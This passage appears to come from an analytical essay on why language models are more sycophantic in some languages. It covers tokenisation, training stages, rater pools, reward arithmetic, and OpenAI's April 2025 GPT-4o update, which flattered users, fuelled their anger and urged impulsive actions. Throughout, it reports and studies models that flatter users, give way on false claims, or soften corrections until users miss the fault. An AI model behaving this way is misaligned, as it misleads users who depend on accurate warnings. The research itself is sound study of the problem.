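Models' weak command of the language probably explains part of the high rates in languages such as Khmer, and the gap between Hindi and Tamil in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Shah and colleagues propose more specifically that models are more sycophantic in poorly covered languages because they split words into many small tokens and so represent their meaning badly. In Mistral and Qwen, languages with more tokens per word did have higher sycophancy rates. The researchers call their evidence causal, but those languages also tend to have less training text, and their comparison does not separate the effect of token splitting from that of scarce text.

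Competence cannot explain why Qwen gave way most in its best language, and it only partly explains the responses in *Pushback in a Haystack*. Most of the models whose intermediate reasoning the researchers could read reasoned almost entirely in English, even when they answered in another language. Starting the response with "Wait a minute", or a translation of it, often increased pushback without any new training, although it sometimes led models to reject true statements as well. The models evidently had some ability to spot the errors but did not always use it.

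A model may detect an error but lack natural ways to point it out. The researchers left Hindi and Yoruba out of their experiment with people because models did not consistently write natural-sounding responses in those languages. A model with few Yoruba phrases for disagreement might sound indirect by accident.

Most of a model's examples of how people write in a language come from pretraining. If Chinese writers often hedge in textbooks and articles, a model could learn to hedge in Chinese before any rater sees its responses. Training on translated or very formal text could also give it a manner that few speakers use in conversation.

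Prompt wording has the most direct experimental support, because Sattigeri changed the wording but not the language. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) found in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* that a sophisticated tone made some models defer more than a claim to expertise did. They also found differences between national varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese. Prompts that mean the same thing can therefore differ in how much authority they convey.

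Aldahlawi and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with 123 opinions in Spanish but only seven in Portuguese. Cultural differences between Spanish and Portuguese speakers are unlikely to be large enough to explain the gap, and Claude agreed slightly more often in Portuguese. Wording, or some interaction between wording and model, might explain this result too.

### Local and foreign raters

Preference data could produce differences between languages in more than one way. Hindi-speaking raters may have rewarded praise and gentle correction. Or a developer may have collected most of its preferences in English, and only part of their effect carried over to Hindi. For example, if raters or safety teams had discouraged flattery in English, the model might still flatter users more in Hindi. Aldahlawi and colleagues similarly propose that measures against sycophancy work better in English than in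 Arabic.

The responses would look the same in both cases. In the first, the extra praise reflects what Hindi speakers like, whereas in the second it could appear without any Hindi speaker having expressed a preference, and many might dislike it.

The five models that praised most in Hindi come from at least three companies, which presumably used different rater pools. This slightly favours a shared cause, such as the prompts or public Hindi text, although companies can hire raters through the same vendors. None of these measurements is evidence that raters caused the differences.

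The finished model's responses cannot show how much pretraining and preference training each contributed to a difference between languages. Suppose that 65 per cent of a model's corrections in Hindi are purely indirect, compared with 30 per cent in English. Pretraining might have produced the whole gap of 35 points, in which case raters had no effect on it. Pretraining might also have produced a gap of 50 points, which raters' preferences then reduced by 15. Testing more prompts would measure the 35-point gap more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

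### Before and after preference training

Researchers can divide the gap if the developer releases checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They would give each checkpoint the same false statements in both languages and measure how much the gap changes. If $H$ and $E$ are the shares of purely indirect corrections in Hindi and English, the contribution of preference training is:

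$$\Delta = (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

The figures below are invented. Supervised fine-tuning is the stage in which a model learns from example answers, usually just before preference training.

| Checkpoint | English | Hindi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 72% | 27 points |
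| After preference training | 30% | 65% | 35 points |

Here $\Delta$ is (65 − 72) − (30 − 45) = 8 points. Most of the gap existed before any preference training. The last stage widened it but also made the Hindi corrections more direct, so it would be wrong to conclude that raters taught the model to be indirect in Hindi.

The comparison would not show whose preferences mattered. Hindi-speaking raters might have valued directness less than English-speaking ones, or English preferences might have carried over only partly to Hindi. Readers could distinguish these explanations only if the developer published its raters' languages and locations, and how many of the judgements came from people rather than models. For example, Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from GPT-4o's preference judgements.

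Studies of training stages suggest that sycophancy may not come mainly from preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in Tülu 3 and two other open model families, and concluded that preference training plays a secondary role. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested whether models would abandon correct answers when other AI models appeared to disagree. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the pretrained model did so at least as often as the finished one. The finished models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so this result cannot separate the effect of raters from that of fine-tuning.

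Other evidence is less consistent. According to the review in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and others found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's pretrained ones. Another study found that instruction tuning increased sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most evidence of an increase after preference training is observational and often cannot show whether the cause is the learned reward, the method that optimises the model against it, or both.

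These studies measure agreement or yielding, and a model can become less likely to yield without becoming blunter. A study of criticism would need to count phrases at each checkpoint, as *Pushback in a Haystack* did for finished models. This is harder with pretrained models, because they continue a text instead of answering a user, and their behaviour may depend on how the researcher sets up the dialogue.

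*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints, uses a first verdict on a moral question that the researchers write for the assistant, followed by a user's opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral line. The neutral line shows how often a model changes its verdict without pressure. Using the same three replies in Hindi and English, a researcher could distinguish a model that yields more to pressure in Hindi from one that is less stable in Hindi generally.

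## How the mix of raters changes the trained model

Comparing a model before and after preference training can show whether its corrections became blunter or gentler, but not how they would have changed with other raters. Simple arithmetic shows how much the mix of raters could matter under ideal conditions. Several teams have also trained models on the preferences of different groups, but their data concerned gender, local customs or social values, not criticism.

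### From votes to a model's habits

Suppose that raters compare a direct and a gentle response to the meal-delivery plan. Both now state the loss on each box, so they differ only in manner. Raters in group A choose the direct response 70 per cent of the time, and raters in group B choose it 25 per cent of the time. If group A supplies 80 per cent of the votes, the direct response wins 61 per cent of them:

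$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.61$$

If each group supplies half of the votes, the direct response wins 47.5 per cent.

A reward model that fits these votes exactly sets the difference between the two rewards, $\Delta$, so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the observed share of votes, $s$:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{direct}} - r_{\text{gentle}} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The difference is 0.447 for the pool dominated by group A and −0.100 for the even pool.

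The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to an earlier version of itself, the reference model, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe. The usual penalty for moving away is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Let $q$ be the chance that the reference model gives the direct response, $p$ the chance that the trained model does, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is:

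$$p\Delta - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting its slope to zero gives the best value of $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the trained model gives the direct response about 99 per cent of the time after learning from the first pool and 27 per cent after learning from the even one. The two pools' votes differed by only 13.5 percentage points, but the models differ by about 72. The penalty weight controls this exaggeration:

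| Penalty weight | Direct responses, 80% group A | Direct responses, even pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 27% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 12% |

At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At lower weights it gives the more popular response more often, because only the penalty stops it from always doing so. The results also depend on the reference model. If that model gave the direct response only 10 per cent of the time, the figures for a weight of 0.1 would be 91 and 4 per cent.

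The two responses earn equal rewards when group A supplies about 56 per cent of the votes. Near that point, a small change in recruitment has a large effect. Raising group A's share from 50 to 60 per cent increases the model's share of direct responses from 27 to 69 per cent. With 1,000 votes from an evenly split pool, ordinary sampling error alone could put the share of direct responses anywhere between about 10 and 56 per cent. A researcher who trained one model per pool could easily mistake this sampling error for an effect of culture.

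All this assumes that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that the language model has only two responses to choose from, and that training continues until it reaches the best trade-off. Real reward models have to generalise from one plan to another, and developers often stop training earlier. Buyl and colleagues studied how raters prioritise conflicting principles, such as being accurate and calming an anxious patient. They found that reward models could match the human priorities closely, but that RLHF may not be enough to pass those priorities on to the language model. So although the method pushes towards 99 per cent, a real model may stop well short of it.

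### Hidden groups and the Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled reward can be highest for one that most raters would not choose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's group. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of responses equally often and the data are unlimited, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average share of votes against the others.

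Suppose a third response to the meal-delivery plan praises it without mentioning the price. Sixty per cent of the raters prefer the direct response, then the gentle one, then the praise. The other 40 per cent prefer the gentle response, then the praise, then the direct one.

| Response | Against direct | Against gentle | Against praise only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
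| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Praise only | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle response earns the highest reward, although 60 per cent of raters like the direct one best. If the developer dropped the praise-only response from the comparisons, the direct response would earn the highest reward. A developer can therefore change how a model criticises by changing which responses the same raters compare.

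Raters in the majority could also change the result by voting insincerely. If they claimed to prefer praise to gentle criticism, the gentle response's average would fall to 40 per cent and the direct response would win. The data would then contain many votes for empty praise from people who wanted bluntness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known for the Borda count. It probably matters little for paid raters, who seldom know which other responses will be compared or who else will rate them, but an organised group of users could exploit it.

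Votes also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which does serious harm to the few who need it. The same can happen with criticism. Suppose that 80 per cent of users find a hedged criticism slightly more pleasant and gain one point each, while 20 per cent miss the warning and lose ten points each. The hedge wins the vote by four to one, but users lose an average of 1.2 points from it.

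Collecting more votes would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences is risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response, much like the models that Zhang and colleagues built to find contested pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested theirs on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When one version of the model learned only from the helpfulness data, the response text explained 89 per cent of the variation in estimated scores. The figure was 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 per cent for both together.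 The drop correctly indicated a hidden difference in what the raters had judged.

The same model lets a developer penalise responses that some raters would score very low. In the experiment, another version of the model with this penalty preferred a harmful response to a safe one for 13.4 per cent of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 25.1 per cent for a standard reward model. The benefit is less clear for criticism, because a response that nobody strongly dislikes might be frank and kind, or just too vague to offend anyone.

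### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied whose ratings were used to train models and measured the results. Each of 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. An uncensored model wrote the responses, some of which were hostile or crude. The definition of toxicity included rudeness and disrespect, so the toxicity scale is the closest of the five to a judgement of harsh criticism.

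The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven base models and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

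These gaps are good evidence that the rater pool can change a model, but their direction is harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants gave the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. People who give most responses a high mark provide less information about which ones are better. GPT-4o mini's scores for emotional awareness may also have been closer to those white liberals would give. The training sets were also small. The 138 Black participants rated five responses each, so the model for that group could have learned from at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

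Ali and colleagues did not train separate American and German models. The extended version of the paper (2025) does compare the two countries' ratings and reports no significant difference on any of the five scales after adjustment for age, gender, politics and ethnicity:

| Scale | Odds of a higher rating in Germany, relative to the US | p |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.325 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.333 |
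| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.766 |
| Stereotyping | 0.89 | 0.119 |
| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.073 |

The data don't rule out a modest difference. For helpfulness, the odds could be about a quarter lower in Germany. The Germans also read machine-translated responses, which could have hidden or created a difference. These figures compare only overall ratings, not reactions to direct and gentle wording.

How the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. About three people on average rated each response, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only the responses on which everyone agreed by 0.039. The difference between using every rating and taking a majority vote, 0.084, is more than twice the gap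 between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

Keeping every rating may have helped partly by providing more training data. Raters rarely all agreed, so requiring full agreement discarded most of the responses. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response, as majority voting does. The amount of data therefore probably does not explain why majority voting did worse, unless many responses had no majority, which can happen when three people choose among five options.

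The earlier example shows how majority voting can amplify a pool's preference. Suppose that five people drawn from the pool dominated by group A judge each pair, and the developer records only the majority's choice. The direct response then wins 70 per cent of the recorded comparisons instead of 61, and its reward advantage rises from 0.447 to 0.846. With the even pool and a penalty weight of 0.1, majority voting reduces the model's share of direct responses from 27 to 13 per cent. Ali and colleagues could say which method worked best because people agree that less toxicity is better. There is no such agreement about directness, so a developer who chose majority voting for convenience would be training the model to favour one style more strongly than the raters did.

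### Training on native and national preferences

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, trained four models on judgements by native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. The dataset has 3,490 questions about subjects such as local customs, proverbs and social norms, with 31,700 responses. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters scored the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the models on the best and worst response to each question. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture.

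| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, though Mistral, which started out weakest, hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. So a few people's judgements can noticeably change a model. In Chinese, two people rated the responses to all 1,513 training questions. A developer who used a pool this small to train a model in a "Chinese" manner of criticism would mostly get the manner those two people liked. Nine other people rated a sample of the responses and largely agreed with the original raters, but people who agree on whether an answer gets a custom right may still disagree about tone.

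The improvement probably comes more from the questions than from the raters' nationality. Guo and colleagues also trained the models on 1,100 Chinese pairs from HelpSteer3, whose multilingual raters were most often in China. This lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models, with Gemma's falling from 6.49 to 6.13. HelpSteer3 covers general requests, and its raters had different instructions. In a further experiment with Llama, Guo and colleagues varied the subject of the questions but not the raters. Training on questions about foreign cultures helped with questions about the local one, provided that half of the pairs were local.

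*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers to an international values survey instead of recruiting raters. The answers came from 100 people in each of 20 countries, and language models turned them into about 500,000 invented preferences. For instance, if someone answered that family matters more than work, a model could invent a user with a dilemma about overtime, paired with one response that fits this priority and one that does not. All the text is in English.

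The researchers trained one model each for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and compared each model's advice on 900 dilemmas with its country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of national culture among middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3 per cent. The trained models improved on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions, including assertiveness, which covers how confrontational people are and is the closest of the nine to directness.

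Indian, Brazilian and Japanese evaluators also noticed the difference. The estimated probability that they would choose the adapted model's response over the original model's was 66 per cent. For Brazil alone it was 58 per cent, which could be due to chance. But the researchers asked which response was more typical of the country's values, not which one the evaluators would rather receive. They had also selected the dilemmas on which the two models differed most.

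Each model moved towards its country, but the five remained very similar to one another, preserving only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' GLOBE scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserved 30 per cent. This similarity is compatible with the exaggeration in the worked example, because training can make each model very consistent while a shared starting point and similar training text keep the models close together. National preference data may therefore not produce models that differ as much as the countries' raters do.

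In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) divided the real votes in Community Alignment by country and trained separate models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Another model had first explained each vote in terms of personality, cultural dimensions, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. On average, the country models matched national survey answers and norms 8.59 per cent better than the best alternative tested.

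For India, the original Llama model scored 0.490 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the votes raised this to 0.653, and adding the explanations raised it to 0.738, so most of the improvement came from the votes. The explanations may be unreliable because the model that wrote them knew each rater's demographic profile and choice but not their reasons. It may have attributed a vote to a stereotype, such as deference to authority, when the rater chose based on length. Dey and colleagues also translated everything into English, which removes most of the native wording that a study of criticism would need.

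### Pooled, group-specific and personalised rewards

A developer who knows that raters disagree can keep one pooled reward, fit a reward for each group, or fit one for each person. To compare these options, suppose that each person in the worked example has a fixed preference, so that 70 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B always want directness. Group A makes up 80 per cent of users, and each model always uses the manner with the higher reward.

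| Reward | Group A users satisfied | Group B users satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70% | 25% | 61% |
| One per group | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| One per person, with perfect knowledge | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separate group rewards greatly help group B and do not harm group A. But 29 per cent of users still receive the manner they dislike, because for them the model has only replaced a general norm with their own group's norm. The developer must also know which group each user belongs to. Language is a poor guide, since a request in French may come from Paris, Dakar or Montreal, and asking users their nationality before criticising a business plan would seem odd.

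A personalised reward avoids group labels but has to learn each user's taste. Suppose a user has a settled preference about frankness and follows it in 80 per cent of choices. The majority choice in five comparisons between responses that differ only in frankness will identify that preference 94 per cent of the time, but such comparisons are rare in ordinary use. If the 70 per cent reflects people's changing moods rather than lasting differences between them, as the inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest it partly might, a personalised reward has less to learn and a smaller advantage.

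Current results suggest that knowing a person's background helps only a little. On a benchmark of personal preferences across many subjects, the models from Dey and colleagues picked the preferred response 66.89 per cent of the time, against 64.40 per cent for a strong general reward model. On PRISM they beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by more, scoring 68.70 per cent against 63.45 for Brazil and 64.20 per cent against 59.34 for India. These scores cover all kinds of choices, so they do not measure how well a model could predict a user's taste in criticism. In the example, a model would have to predict that taste correctly more than 71 per cent of the time to do better than one reward per group.

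### User approval as a training signal

Personalised rewards would probably depend on feedback from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which such feedback gained too much influence. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

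The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier that it focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers had found the model slightly "off" before its release, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well in trials against the existing version.

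Changing the weight of such a signal can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward is 0.3 points higher for a correction than for agreement, while user feedback is 0.5 points higher for agreement. If the developer gives user feedback a weight of 0.4, the correction keeps an advantage of 0.1 points. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that was equally likely to correct or agree before training then corrects the user 73 per cent of the time. If the weight of user feedback rises to 0.8 and everyone's preferences stay the same, agreement has an advantage of 0.1 points and the model corrects the user 27 per cent of the time.

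OpenAI's explanation is an after-the-fact diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, but it concerns a commercial model with a very large number of users. It also shows that the rater pool can include unrecruited users who choose to press the feedback buttons. If people in some countries press them more often, those countries will influence the model more than their share of users would suggest.

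### Adapting criticism to local taste

If groups prefer different kinds of criticism, a developer could give each group what its raters choose. One objection is that this would excuse sycophancy. Raters in one country might reward responses that praise a business plan and leave out its faults, and users there would then receive fewer warnings than users elsewhere. A cultural preference for praise would not make the business less likely to fail. In the American experiments on personal conflicts, the replies that people rated more highly were probably worse advice, and there is no reason to think this happens only with Americans.

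Defenders of adaptation can reply that the correction may stay the same while how it is delivered varies. Every version would include the fact that the business loses two euros on each box. One might open with that figure, another might first acknowledge the work behind the plan, and a Japanese version might use polite verb endings. Before raters see the candidate responses, developers could remove any that omit the fault. They could also reduce raters' discretion, which Buyl and colleagues criticise, by telling them to put accuracy ahead of comfort and to vote on tone only when responses are equally accurate.

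The reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but manner and content are hard to separate, since a tactful hedge also weakens the literal claim. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, some kinds of response that contained a correction failed to change readers' beliefs, so requiring the fault to appear somewhere in the text is not enough. A better rule would fix what readers understand. The developer would choose the response $y$ that group $g$ likes most, among those that enough of its members understand:

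$$\max_y\; m_g(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_g(y) \geq c^*$$

Here $m_g(y)$ is how much the group likes the response's manner, $c_g(y)$ is the share of its members who can state the fault after reading it, and $c^*$ is the minimum acceptable share. Suppose 75 per cent of a group like a hedged version but only 60 per cent understand it, while 55 per cent like a warm and explicit version that 95 per cent understand. With a minimum of 90 per cent, the developer would use the explicit version, because the group's liking for a version counts only if enough members understand it. Checking understanding requires readers from each group, because AI judges tend to understate differences between countries.

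Another objection is that adaptation stereotypes people. An Indian programmer who wants a blunt code review gains nothing from a model that softens it because other Indians value harmony. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to what is typical of their country, but may erase real differences if it ignores national tendencies. In their test, one evaluator described an adapted model's response as "quintessentially Indian", which could mean that it was accurate or that it was clichéd.

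Holding the correction fixed does not answer this objection, because the programmer still receives it in an unwanted manner. Letting users choose between blunt and gentle criticism would answer it better. The developer would not have to guess their nationality, and the rule about understanding could still apply to both options. However, most people never change a default, so the developer would still need to pick one, and a default based on pooled votes would favour whichever group cast most of them.

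Keeping the correction fixed also assumes that there is a definite error to correct, such as a mistake in the arithmetic about meal boxes. But people may disagree about whether a plan to give a job to a cousin instead of a better-qualified stranger is a fault at all. PLURAL deliberately preserves such disagreements, and even generates arguments for bribery when a survey respondent considered it justifiable. The GLOBE dimension that measures equality between men and women hardly moved on average, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change. When raters disagree about the substance of a criticism, a developer cannot vary only its manner.
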